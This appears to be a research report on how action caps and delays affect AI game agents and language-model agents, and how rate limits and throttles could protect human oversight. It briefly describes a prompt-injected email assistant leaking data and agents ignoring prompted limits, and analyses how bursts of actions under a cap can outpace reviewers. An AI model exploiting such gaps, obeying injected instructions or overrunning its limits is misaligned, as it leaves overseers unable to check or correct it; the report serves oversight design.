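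Other drivers make racing less predictable. Wurman and colleagues explain that a person may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would, and that a car following closely will hit theirs from behind unless it has allowed for this. GT Sophy learned to allow for it by training against a variety of opponents. A delay would leave it less time to correct a wrong prediction, so it might have to keep a greater distance and pass less often. This would change its driving style, but the delay tests covered only lap times. GT Sophy raced against people without an added delay, both in July 2021, when a team of four top drivers beat it by 86 points to 70, and in October, when an improved version beat them by 104 to 52.

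Wurman and colleagues defended this in their reply to the referees. They argued that reaction time matters less in racing than in games that consist of quick reflexes, and that the human drivers' smoother control offset any advantage GT Sophy had, since people could adjust their steering 60 times a second. The second argument is hard to square with their own finding that GT Sophy gained nothing substantial from acting more than ten times a second.

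Agents that drive from images face unintended delays. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that received images 67 milliseconds late because of the capture equipment. Its developers kept the lag because they considered it fair to human players, so there is no version without it for comparison. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) reports that slow image delivery made it difficult to train a later agent, for Gran Turismo 7, in real time.

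### Super Smash Bros. Melee

In Super Smash Bros. Melee, usually two characters fight at close range and try to knock each other off a platform. The game runs at 60 frames a second. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes agents that reacted within two frames, or 33 milliseconds, and surpassed professional players. Agents trained with an added delay of two or four frames were still fairly strong, but performance dropped sharply at around six to ten frames, or 100 to 167 milliseconds, which is still well below human reaction time.

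In 2018, Firoiu and colleagues placed a queue between the agent and the game, so that each action took effect a fixed number of steps late. The agent could see what was in the queue. They trained a separate agent for each delay. They tested delays of up to 333 milliseconds on six Atari games. Scores fell significantly in five, and the results for Ms. Pac-Man were mixed. In Melee, the agents trained for a day against the game's hardest built-in opponent. Those with longer delays, up to 250 milliseconds, learned more slowly and ended with much lower rewards.

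These agents had the full enlarged state, so they weren't missing any information that a delayed player could have had. They must have struggled partly because the information was hard to use. A Melee character can be in any of more than three hundred animation states, such as jumping, rolling, lying stunned or halfway through a particular attack, and the right action depends on which. Tiny differences in distance also decide whether an attack hits. To choose well, the network had to predict from the queue where its character would be and what it would be doing a fifth of a second later.

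Firoiu and colleagues therefore gave the agent a second network, P, that predicts the next state from a state and an action. The agent starts with the last state it has seen and applies its pending actions to it one by one, oldest first. Each round works out

new estimate = P(previous estimate, next pending action).

After d rounds of prediction, the agent has an estimate of the state in which its new action will take effect, and it chooses an action for that state. During training, the software compares each prediction with what happened in the game. It also credits an action only with rewards that arrive after the action takes effect, because the action can't have caused any earlier ones.

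Three agents were trained with the same delay of about 217 milliseconds, or four steps. One made no predictions, one predicted two steps ahead and one predicted all four. Against the built-in opponent, prediction was a slight handicap, because that opponent is easy to exploit without it and the extra network needed for prediction slowed training. But when the three agents trained against one another, the one that predicted all four steps beat both of the others by a wide margin.

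Finally, they tested their agents on Professor Pro, the best player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world:

| Average reaction delay | Prediction | Days of training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 ms | None | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 208 ms | Whole delay | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 242 ms | Whole delay | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The agents that predicted did better, but 21 games are too few to prove much. If the five wins had fallen at random among those games, the agent without prediction would still have had a 15% chance of winning none of its six. The games between agents are better evidence.

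Even the best of these agents lost more games than they won against a player outside the world's top forty, although agents without the delay had beaten professionals a year earlier. The two sets of agents differed in more than their reactions, so this comparison doesn't show exactly how much the delay weakened them. But together with the sharp drop in 2017 and the falling rewards of 2018, it strongly suggests that delay harmed agents far more in Melee than it seems to have done in the other games. A Dota 2 team can make up for some lost exchanges with a better plan, while a Melee match consists of little besides such exchanges.

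The delay did not make the agents act less often. An agent that acts on every second frame takes 1,800 actions a minute, however old its information is. Firoiu and colleagues suggested that agents might learn better if they could decide not to act, because it would be easier to tell which actions led to a reward. They also thought that human limits might lead agents to more interesting strategies that people could relate to. But they reported only rewards and match results, which don't show whether the agents' style changed.

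The researchers never tested an agent with an added delay without training it further. When they lengthened their best agent's delay from six steps to seven, they retrained it for a week before it played. An agent that predicts ahead could in principle handle the extra step without retraining by running its model for one more round, but it would be relying on predictions further ahead than any it had practised, and errors grow with each round.

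Prediction also has two limits that more training would not remove. The model treats the opponent as part of the environment, so it can predict what the opponent usually does in a given state, but not whether the opponent will freely choose a high attack or a low one. Each extra step of delay also requires another round of prediction before the agent can act. With a delay of nine steps, or about 308 milliseconds, the computation was too slow to keep up with the game, so the agent could not play against people.

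## Do language-model agents ration their actions when these are counted?

In experiments published in 2025, language-model agents achieved more with a limited number of actions when they were shown a running count of how many they had left. They mostly used about as many actions as the same agents without the count. It is less clear whether they saved actions for decisive moments, because the researchers did not record when the agents used them. In ARC-AGI-3, the main current game test that counts actions, agents aren't told that their actions are counted.

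### Limits that arrive as text

A language-model agent runs in a loop. A program called a harness sends the model a description of the situation, and the model writes some reasoning and names an action. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The action may be a move in a game or a "tool call", such as a web search or a command to a computer.

AlphaStar trained under its cap, so it could learn from the games it lost how to play within it. A language model usually first encounters a cap when it starts a task, and it has no information about the cap unless someone has included it in the prompt. It then has to infer from that written description how to act within the cap.

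A language model can also think for much longer between actions than AlphaStar could, writing pages of reasoning before a single move. If a cap counts only actions, the model can replace some actions with reasoning. For example, it can infer from earlier rooms that a door is locked instead of trying the handle.

Software must enforce a limit, by refusing extra actions or stopping the run, because agents do not always obey a limit written in a prompt. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gave agents tasks with a fixed budget and a price for each tool call. The agents often overspent, and reporting their costs in the prompt did not reliably prevent it. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), the researchers told a coding agent not to restart game levels by itself, but it sometimes did.

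### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. According to the foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover what the controls do and how to win. On each turn it presses one of five keys, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell. The game changes only when the player acts, so a slow player is at no disadvantage.

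An action is any input that affects the game. Reasoning and tool calls do not count, but restarting a level does. An agent's experiments therefore count only when it runs them in the game.

For each level, the foundation compares the agent with a human baseline, which is roughly the number of actions taken by the middle person among those who finished the level:

credit = (human actions / agent's actions)²

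According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline keeps 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many keeps 1%. The credit stops rising once the agent uses about 13% fewer actions than the baseline. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels carry more weight than early ones. An agent cannot use the actions it saves on one level to improve its score on another.

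The foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the median human number of actions on a level, because a full test of a leading model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. This has little effect on the score for that level, since finishing it at that point would earn only 4% credit, and the foundation therefore considers the effect on scores negligible. But if the cut-off ends the whole game, an agent that was slow to understand an early level also misses the later ones, where it might have done well.

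The prompt in the foundation's report tells the agent that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply, but doesn't mention the count or the cut-off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also reports that models don't learn how they will be scored and can't see their score during play. The test therefore measures how many actions an agent happens to need, and can't show whether it would ration them if it knew they were limited.

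The human testers had little reason to ration their actions either, because they received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved, however many actions they took. Some still restarted levels they had already worked out, to finish them more efficiently.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The best scores rose very quickly during 2026. The July figure comes from ARC Prize's results for Claude Opus 5, and the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

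| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, as rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

The score at release, 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, was so low that wasted actions can't explain it. The model's main problem was that it could not solve the games. Because of the cut-off, an agent earns at least about 4% credit for any level it finishes. Claude Opus 4.6 can therefore have finished no more than about an eighth of the levels, weighted as they are in the score, even if it finished each one as slowly as the rules allowed.

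Astra's 62.7% is harder to interpret. An agent could get that score by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on 62.7% of the levels, by weight, and failing the rest. ARC Prize found that a leading model either fails to understand a game or, once it does, plays it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even on levels they could solve. The finding suggests Astra lost most of its points on levels it never finished.

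The two September scores differ because the harnesses kept different information from turn to turn. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. ARC Prize's other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it grows too long. OpenAI had tested similar settings in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The official harness then deleted the model's hidden reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed both problems, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

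OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its official score, but ARC Prize later found a large effect with Astra too. Nobody retrained the model or gave it a new reason to save actions in either case. An agent that forgets what it has learned must repeat its experiments, and in this test the repeated actions count against it. Better memory removed that waste and also let the agent finish levels it had been failing. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

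### Where Astra saved its actions

Astra scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting. In that setup, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. Credit stops rising once an agent uses about 13% fewer actions than the baseline, so even an agent that knew the scoring rules would gain nothing from cutting further. The extra reduction is probably a by-product of how Astra plays.

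Much of the saving probably came from exploration. No player can finish a level in fewer actions than its shortest solution requires, but the number of experiments needed to find that solution can vary a lot. However, people also take detours after they have understood a game, and ARC Prize gives only total actions per level. Comparing each game record with the shortest solution could show how much Astra saved while exploring and how much afterwards.

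Astra's notes suggest that it worked out sequences of moves before making them. In one game, it wrote down an order in which to lengthen and shorten several coloured mechanisms. In another test, where it could also write and run programs, it built a solver for a maze with moving guards. The solver modelled the guards' patrols, and Astra checked its predictions against the game. A move tried in such a program does not count as an action. AlphaStar had no comparable way around its cap, because it could not stop the game to simulate a battle.

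However, more reasoning does not always mean fewer actions. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at its low setting and 62.7% at its maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including with reasoning off. Good memory thus reduced both the number of actions Astra took and the amount of text it used. On games that it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with the Provider Adapter.

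### Agents that could see their remaining calls

Researchers need to tell agents about a limit to find out whether they ration their actions. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two groups of agents. Ordinary agents worked until they finished or the software stopped them, while the others also saw after each tool call how many calls they had used and how many remained. Both groups had the same limits and ran on the same models, without extra training for the test.

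They used three kinds of task. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent web searching, with separate limits for searches and for page visits. In a customer-service test with 114 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash dealt with a simulated shopper. In a coding test of 500 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash Preview tried to repair software faults by issuing commands. The table shows the average number of calls per task and the share of tasks the agents completed correctly:

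| Task and limit | Without count: calls | Without count: success | With count: calls | With count: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions, 10 searches and 10 page visits | 8.5 | 10.3% | 9.6 | 12.8% |
| Customer service, 10 calls | 6.3 | 47.8% | 5.4 | 55.5% |
| Customer service, 30 calls | 6.6 | 59.0% | 6.7 | 61.4% |
| Customer service, 50 calls | 6.6 | 59.0% | 6.8 | 63.2% |
| Coding, 50 calls | 46.0 | 36.8% | 45.7 | 55.4% |
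| Coding, 70 calls | 53.6 | 63.0% | 55.1 | 70.0% |

The coding result is the most striking. With a limit of 50 calls, both agents made about 46, but the one that saw the count repaired 50% more faults than the ordinary agent, which didn't see it. The limit clearly held the ordinary agent back, because it made more calls and succeeded much more often when allowed 60 or 70. Since both agents made about the same number of calls under the limit of 50, the one that saw the count must have used them differently.

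The agent that could see how many calls it had left may not have used them very differently, however. An agent that doesn't know about the limit may still be testing a repair when the software stops it, while one that sees three calls left can hand in what it has. That alone could produce a large gain, even if the agent chose its earlier calls no better. Checking this would require knowing how many of the ordinary agent's failures were unfinished repairs, which Liu and colleagues do not report.

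Calls near the end also seem to have been valuable in customer service. Lowering the limit from 30 to 10 reduced the ordinary agent's calls by only 0.3 per task on average, but its success rate fell by 11 points. If the lost tasks account for all the missing calls, the agent was about three calls short on each of them. It had presumably gathered the information it needed and was stopped just before it could complete the customer's request. The agent with the count recovered more than two-thirds of that loss while making fewer calls. This is the study's best evidence that an agent dropped calls it didn't need, though the study doesn't report which ones.

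On the web questions, the agent with the count used more of its allowance than the ordinary agent with the same limit. It made 8.5 searches against 7.9, and 1.1 page visits against 0.6. Liu and colleagues emphasise that it used 40% fewer searches for about the same accuracy, but they are comparing it with an ordinary agent that was allowed 100, so much of the reduction comes from the tighter limit. The shift towards page visits is more interesting, because a full page contains details that a list of search results leaves out.

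The gains in accuracy on these questions were small. When both agents had limits of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.6% without the count and 14.6% with it, and each figure varied by about 1.2 points over three runs. But the agent with the count did better in all nine of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, which covered three models on three sets of questions.

### Stopping early, planning and packing

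Ordinary search agents often stopped well before reaching their limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14 searches whether its limit was 30 or 100, and only 0.8% of questions used up a limit of 50. Liu and colleagues found that the agent stopped when it settled on an answer or concluded that it was stuck, without knowing how much of its budget was left. A higher limit is of little use to such an agent, but agents that saw the count kept improving as the limit rose.

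Gemini 2.5 Flash searched about twice as much and ran into its limits more often. It used all its searches on 43% of the questions when allowed 30, compared with 3% when allowed 100. But its accuracy was only slightly lower with the smaller limit, at 9% instead of 10%. The extra searches had achieved little, and the same may be true of the actions AlphaStar lost when DeepMind halved its cap.

These experiments can't show that an agent will devise a rationing strategy just from seeing a number. The search prompt included advice on how to use the budget as well as the count. The advice was to run three to five varied searches at a time while at least 70% of the budget remained, and a single focused one when less than 30% did. Liu and colleagues present examples in which the agent searched broadly with a large budget and precisely with a small one. They attribute this to budget awareness, but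 it is also what the prompt advised. The coding agents received nearly the same advice, adapted to commands. Testing the count and the advice separately would show which of the two helped.

The agents could not get extra searches by batching them, since each query in a batch used one unit of the search budget. In the coding test, one call could contain several commands. The study doesn't report the number of commands per call, but with a limit of 50, the token cost per call was only about 3% higher for agents that saw the count, and some of that came from reading the count. They probably did not write much more in each call. In customer service, the token cost per call was about 20% higher under the tightest limit. This could reflect more thought before each call or conversation with the shopper, which uses tokens but no calls.

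Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate agent, BATS, which is instructed to keep a checklist of steps and check each proposed answer. If a check fails, it decides whether to continue or try another approach based on how much of the budget remains. With limits of 100, BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions, about twice the ordinary agent's share. It made 87 searches and 14 page visits per question, compared with the ordinary agent's 14 and 1, so part of its advantage came from using far more of the budget. It still did better than an ordinary agent that used up the same budget on repeated attempts and took the most common answer.

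Planning contributed less to that result than checking did. When Liu and colleagues let BATS stop at its first verified answer, it scored 18.7%. Without the planning instructions it scored 17.0%, and without the checks 15.4%. On a Chinese set of questions, BATS's first answers with only five searches and five page visits allowed were more accurate than the ordinary agent's at any limit. However, the designers had written the planning and checking into the prompt, so the agent did not decide on its own to plan more when calls were scarce.

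### Estimating what a task will cost

To ration its actions, an agent needs to know both how many it has left and how many the rest of the task will take. Liu and colleagues observed that models often underestimate how much they use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with five leading agents in four environments. At each step, the agent had to give an upper and a lower estimate of the budget it still needed, and to raise an alert if it was unlikely to finish.

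Agents that were better at the tasks were not reliably better at these estimates. The correlation between the two abilities was about 0.35, so one accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the other. The figure is rough because there were so few agents and environments, but it suggests that a stronger model won't necessarily notice in time that it is about to run out of actions. Lin and colleagues also report that training can improve the estimates.

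In these experiments each task had its own budget, so a call left over at the end was worthless. An agent under such a limit should use all its calls if they are likely to help at all, and the search agents given the count moved toward doing so. Saving calls becomes worthwhile when several tasks share a budget, because using a call on one task then means giving up its possible value on another, the same tradeoff discussed above for simpler games.

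*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gives a model 500 questions and a total of $10,000 for web searches, and varies the price of a search from zero to the entire budget. At $20, the model can afford one search per question. At $100, it can afford only one for every five questions, so it should search where its own knowledge is weakest. Some prompts state how many searches remain. Others give only the price, the total budget and the number of searches so far, so the model has to calculate how many remain. If a model rations well with the first type of prompt and badly with the second, its problem is the arithmetic, not judging which questions need a search.

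### StarCraft and League of Legends

Thinking carries no penalty in ARC-AGI-3 because the game waits for the agent to act. StarCraft II normally doesn't wait, so an agent that deliberates at length acts less often and on older information, even without a cap. *DSGBench* tests six language-model agents on StarCraft II and five other games, in both synchronous and asynchronous modes. Its StarCraft II games average about 450 rounds of interaction. If a game lasts ten minutes, that is 45 rounds a minute, about a quarter of AlphaStar's action rate in 2019. However, one response from a language model may lead to several actions.

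DSGBench uses APM and EPM to measure how well an agent makes decisions in real time, in games built around an early attack, so it treats speed as a skill. Its listed settings include the mode, the opponent's strategy and the difficulty, but not a limit on actions. The two rates can therefore show how busy an agent was, but not whether it would use its actions more carefully if they were limited.

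A planned League of Legends match would have put a language-model system under a cap like AlphaStar's. Elon Musk proposed on 25 November 2025 that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, play the best human team in 2026, according to Sheep Esports. Under his terms, reported in International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, the system would watch the screen through a camera, with eyesight no better than a normal human's, and would react and click no faster than a professional. The reigning world champions, T1, accepted, and a co-founder of Riot Games, which publishes the game, offered to discuss it. PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed* cites a Business Insider report that xAI had set up a "war room" to teach Grok the game.

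By April 2026 the match still had no confirmed date, and it does not appear to have taken place since. Musk's terms also did not specify whether a professional's speed meant the fastest clicking at any point in a game or the usual rate in a fight. Those two rates differed by about a factor of two among the StarCraft professionals Korzekwa measured.

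## How far do fair-play caps carry over to caps that protect oversight?

The games help predict when a capped agent is likely to act, but they are a poor guide to how tight an oversight cap should be. AlphaStar acted fastest in battles, whether or not its cap was the reason, and a reviewer who can keep up with an agent's average pace may fall far behind at such moments. But AlphaStar's limits allowed actions many times faster than anyone could check them, and nobody in these game experiments was checking the agent's actions during play. Software developers and financial firms already use caps whose purpose is closer to protecting oversight.

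### Oversight caps in software and trading

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes advice on software security, recommends rate limits to contain damage. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) covers systems in which a language model takes damaging actions because of an unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. To prevent this, OWASP advises developers to remove functions and permissions that the system doesn't need, and to have a person approve high-impact actions. It lists rate limits separately, among measures that "will not prevent Excessive Agency" but can reduce the harm. They lower the number of undesirable actions in a given time, so monitoring is more likely to catch the problem before it becomes serious.

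How much a rate limit helps depends on how soon somebody can step in. Suppose an alert arrives five seconds after the first harmful action, and a person needs another 55 seconds to stop the agent. A limit of 6 actions a minute then allows 6 harmful actions, and a limit of 60 allows 60. Neither limit prevents the first one. In OWASP's example, an assistant that should only summarise a user's email follows instructions hidden in a malicious message and forwards sensitive information to the attacker. A limit on sending would reduce the number of messages that got out, but the first might already contain the most sensitive information. Removing the assistant's permission to send email would prevent it from sending any.

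The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading combine caps with requirements for staff and tools. The European Commission (2016) adopted these rules, known as RTS 6, and they have applied since January 2018 as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). An investment firm must limit the number of messages it sends to submit, change or cancel orders, as well as the price, value and size of each order. The regulation gives no figures for these limits, so each firm chooses its own.

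RTS 6 also requires a throttle that counts how many times a trading strategy has run. When the count reaches a limit the firm set in advance, the software disables the trading system until a designated staff member re-enables it. AlphaStar, by contrast, regained its allowance automatically as time passed.

The firm must monitor its algorithms in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event, and be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. It must also know which algorithm sent each order so that it can withdraw the right ones. The European Commission also requires the firm to have enough skilled staff to manage its algorithms, and expects cautious limits and closer monitoring when the firm first uses an algorithm. The firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the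 order and a designated person has authorised it.

### How trading algorithms responded when exchanges counted their messages

RTS 6 sets out what firms must do, but it contains no evidence of how algorithms behave under the limits. Some evidence comes from a related measure, a fee for traders who send many messages for each trade they complete. Exchanges calculate

order-to-trade ratio = messages sent / trades completed,

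where messages include new orders, changes and cancellations. The fee resembles the price per action in the simpler games, except that it starts only above a threshold. Exchanges introduced it mainly to protect their computers and public confidence in the market, not to give reviewers time. But it does show how traders adapt when somebody counts their actions.

The Oslo Stock Exchange introduced such a fee in September 2012. Members paid 0.05 Norwegian kroner for every message beyond 70 per trade, counted over a month. The exchange excluded orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, as well as changes that improved an order's price or volume, because it wanted to deter only fleeting orders.

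*Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) compared each member's ratio of messages to trades in each stock in May 2012, when the exchange announced the fee, with the ratio in September. In the 64 cases where a member had sent more than 50 messages per trade in May, the ratio fell by 36% on average. In the other 2,311 cases it rose by 54% on average, though the median did not change. Some of this difference would probably have appeared without a fee, because a member with an unusually high ratio in one month is likely to have a more normal one a few months later.

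The decline across the whole market is even harder to attribute to the fee. The average ratio fell from 24.4 in autumn 2011 to 16.7 in autumn 2012, but it had already fallen to 17.3 in the first five months of 2012, before the fee applied. Jørgensen and his co-authors also compared stocks the fee was likely to affect with stocks it was unlikely to affect. The ratio fell by about 11 more for the stocks likely to be affected, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. They found no significant harm to the market.

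Because messages were counted monthly, members who had sent too many early in the month had a reason to send fewer later. The evidence that they did so is slight. Where the ratio exceeded 50 in the first half of September, it fell by 3% on average in the second half, while in the other cases it rose by 28%. The median change was zero in both groups. An earlier draft of the study, also called *Throttling hyperactive robots* (2016), reported that traders had increased their average order size, which would let them trade more per counted action. The abstract of the published version no longer mentions this finding.

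India tried two versions of the fee, and which orders it counted made a large difference. In October 2009, the National Stock Exchange began charging for high order-to-trade ratios in futures and other derivatives (contracts whose value depends on, for example, the price of a share). This fee counted every order from every trader. The fee that India's market regulator imposed in July 2012 counted only orders that came from algorithms and were more than 1% away from the last traded price.

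Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas (2023), in *When is the order-to-trade ratio fee effective?*, compared stocks that had futures with similar stocks that had none, over the three months before and after each fee. The 2009 fee lowered the ratio in the futures market by 4.2, from an average of 25.8. In the ordinary share market, which had no fee, the ratio for the same companies rose by 0.33, from 1.3. Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that traders had moved some of their message-heavy strategies there. The 2012 fee had no measurable effect on the total ratio, but the proportion of futures orders outside the exempt price band fell by 13 percentage points. Traders seem to have moved orders into the exempt band rather than sending fewer. That proportion also fell by 9 points in the ordinary share market, which again had no fee, so the fee may not be the only cause.

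The effect of such fees on trading costs has differed between exchanges. Jørgensen and colleagues cite studies that found gaps between buying and selling prices widened by 15% after a fee in Italy and by 9% after one in Canada. They thought Oslo had avoided this by exempting useful orders. But trading in futures became cheaper after India's 2009 fee, which had no exemptions, so exemptions cannot be the whole explanation. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that the Indian fee removed unproductive orders that had been costly to other traders.

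However, a high ratio does not necessarily mean waste. Khomyn and Putniņš (2021), in *Algos gone wild*, report that traders cancel 97% of orders in US stock markets before the orders are filled, and that high ratios can be legitimate, for example in volatile stocks. A trader who offers to buy at a certain price has to withdraw the offer when the market moves.

India still penalises high order-to-trade ratios, but its regulator eased the rules in a February circular, *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026). From 6 April, the rules exempt any equity option order within 40% or 20 rupees of the option's last price, whichever is greater, as Lokmat Times reported in *OTR norms eased for equity options, effective from April 6* (2026).

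### The two kinds of cap compared

AlphaStar's 2019 cap differs from an oversight cap in most respects that affect its design:

| | AlphaStar's cap of 2019 | An oversight cap |
|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | How fast people play | How fast people can check |
| Excess actions | Do not reach the game | Software may drop them, queue them or halt the agent |
| What counts | Non-duplicate actions, including camera moves | Ideally, whatever a person has to check |
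| Harm | Ends with the game | May be permanent |
| Training | Under the cap | Often without it |
| Scope | One agent | Possibly every agent that the same people supervise |

A cap set at human speed can still be far too fast for human review, because people can click much faster than they can judge somebody else's clicks. AlphaStar could take 264 actions a minute. A reviewer who needs ten seconds to judge an action can review 6 a minute, so 44 reviewers would have to work at once to keep up. Even at a tenth of that rate, AlphaStar would have needed four or five reviewers.

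How the software handles excess actions barely matters in StarCraft, because the agent can repeat a lost order. In other work, dropping an action can leave a task half done. If an agent takes a website offline to update it and the cap discards the step that puts it back online, the site stays down. Queueing preserves every step but carries it out late, when the situation may have changed, so the agent faces the same difficulty as one with a reaction delay. Halting the agent gives people as much time as they need, but an abrupt stop can do damage. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and to plan how they would manage the orders and positions it leaves behind.

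Counting actions is also only a rough measure of a reviewer's work, because one command can delete a single file or a whole archive. RTS 6 deals with this by limiting the value and size of orders as well as the number of messages, so a firm can't stay within its limits by sending a few enormous orders. How a general-purpose agent's cap should account for the size of each action's effect is still an open question.

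More time helps only if people can still do something with it. A trading firm's emergency function can cancel orders that haven't been executed, but it can't reverse a completed trade. A reviewer who finds a bad change to a document an hour later can restore the old version, but one who finds a leaked password can only limit the consequences. A cap therefore keeps the repair work manageable when actions are reversible, but irreversible actions have to be checked before they happen.

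Agents can adapt to an oversight cap through training, as AlphaStar adapted to its limits. Similarly, Jørgensen and colleagues expected fast traders to build the rules of the Oslo fee into their algorithms. But training under a cap rewards an agent for succeeding within the limit, and gives it no reason to make its actions easy to check unless the developer rewards that too.

Under a per-agent limit, the total number of actions that reach a reviewer also grows with the number of agents. OpenAI Five's pace, for example, applied to each hero separately. If twenty agents each take 6 actions a minute, a reviewer who can check 6 a minute will check only one action in twenty. RTS 6 provides for controls at several levels, including single traders, trading desks and the whole firm. A firm that lets clients trade through its systems must apply its own controls to their orders, in addition to any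 the clients use.

### When a reviewer matches the agent's average

Suppose a reviewer can clear 6 actions a minute and the agent may take 360 an hour, which is the same average rate. If the agent spaces its actions evenly, the reviewer finishes each one as the next arrives. But if the agent waits and then takes 120 actions in two minutes, as the hourly cap permits, the reviewer clears only 12 in that time. Reviewing the remaining 108 takes another 18 minutes, even if the agent does nothing more.

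In general, if the agent takes B actions in t minutes and the reviewer clears r a minute, the backlog at the end is B − r × t, and clearing it takes

(B − r × t) / r = B/r − t minutes.

For a given number of actions, the wait is longest when they all arrive at once, so that t is close to zero. Under a cap of N actions per window of T minutes, the longest wait is therefore N/r. If the averages match, N equals r × T, and

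longest wait = N/r = T.

A reviewer who works at the agent's average rate can thus fall behind by as much as the full length of the window. With a sliding window, the delay can't grow beyond that, because an agent that has used its whole allowance has to wait for those actions to leave the window, and by then the reviewer has cleared them. If the cap instead reset at the start of each hour, the agent could take 360 actions just before the reset and 360 just after, leaving the reviewer two hours behind.

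These caps show the effect of changing the total and the window separately:

| Cap, with a sliding window | Most actions per hour | Most that can be waiting | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 per hour | 360 | 360 | 60 minutes |
| 180 per hour | 180 | 180 | 30 minutes |
| 60 per ten minutes | 360 | 60 | 10 minutes |
| 6 per minute | 360 | 6 | 1 minute |

Halving the hourly total still leaves a possible wait of half an hour. Shortening the window to a minute cuts the wait to one minute while allowing the same total. But the total still matters, because it determines whether the reviewer can keep up. If the agent took 7 actions a minute, the backlog would grow by 60 actions an hour, however evenly they were spaced, and after eight hours the reviewer would be 80 minutes behind.

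Matching the average rate of actions to the reviewer's average pace is also too optimistic, because some actions take longer to judge than others. Even if the agent acts at a steady pace, a few difficult actions in a row create a backlog, and the reviewer has no spare time to clear it. The total number of actions allowed therefore has to be somewhat below what the reviewer can handle on average.

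If actions take effect immediately, a mistake at the end of the burst goes unnoticed for 18 minutes, and the agent may have built further work on it by then. If every action has to wait for approval, the mistake does no harm, but the backlog delays the agent's work, and the reviewer may feel pressure to approve actions faster than they can judge them.

A throttle like the one in RTS 6 can limit the backlog directly. Suppose the software halts the agent after 12 actions, and the reviewer re-enables it only after checking all of them. The agent can take those actions at any speed, but the reviewer is never more than two minutes behind. The regulation doesn't say what staff must check before they re-enable a trading system, so a firm whose staff re-enable it out of habit would get little of this benefit.

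Short windows and early halts also have a drawback, because an agent may need a burst of actions to deal with a real emergency. The cap could vary with the risk of the actions, but how to do that well is an open question.

### Which findings transfer

The bunching of actions at decisive moments carries over best, because such moments offer more useful things to do even outside games and without caps. Trading firms face such peaks too, and RTS 6 requires them to test their systems every year with twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. A reviewer should likewise expect most of the work to arrive when mistakes do the most harm. AlphaStar's fastest moments in 2019 ran at about three times its average rate. Those moments were brief, but suppose an agent that averages 6 actions a minute kept up three times that rate for five minutes. A reviewer who could check only 6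 actions a minute would end up ten minutes behind.

It is less certain that a cap would make an agent save actions for these moments, since the recordings of AlphaStar don't establish that AlphaStar saved them. This hardly matters for the reviewer, because a hundred actions taken in one minute take just as long to check if the agent simply had a lot to do.

AlphaStar's small loss of strength at half its standard cap does not predict how much an oversight cap would weaken an agent. The standard cap was loose, and a cap of 6 actions a minute would be only about 2% of it. DeepMind tested nothing between zero and 10% of the standard cap, the range in which extra actions helped the agent most. A single tool call can also accomplish much more than a single StarCraft order, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

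The general pattern that each extra action helps less than the one before is more likely to carry over, since the language-model agents in the customer-service test showed something similar. A developer can therefore hope to tighten a cap somewhat with little loss of performance, but would have to test the agent on its actual work to find out how far.

A small loss of strength also means something different for oversight, because an agent that remains nearly as useful can still do nearly as much damage. The cap then protects people only by giving them time to respond, which doesn't help if nobody is watching.

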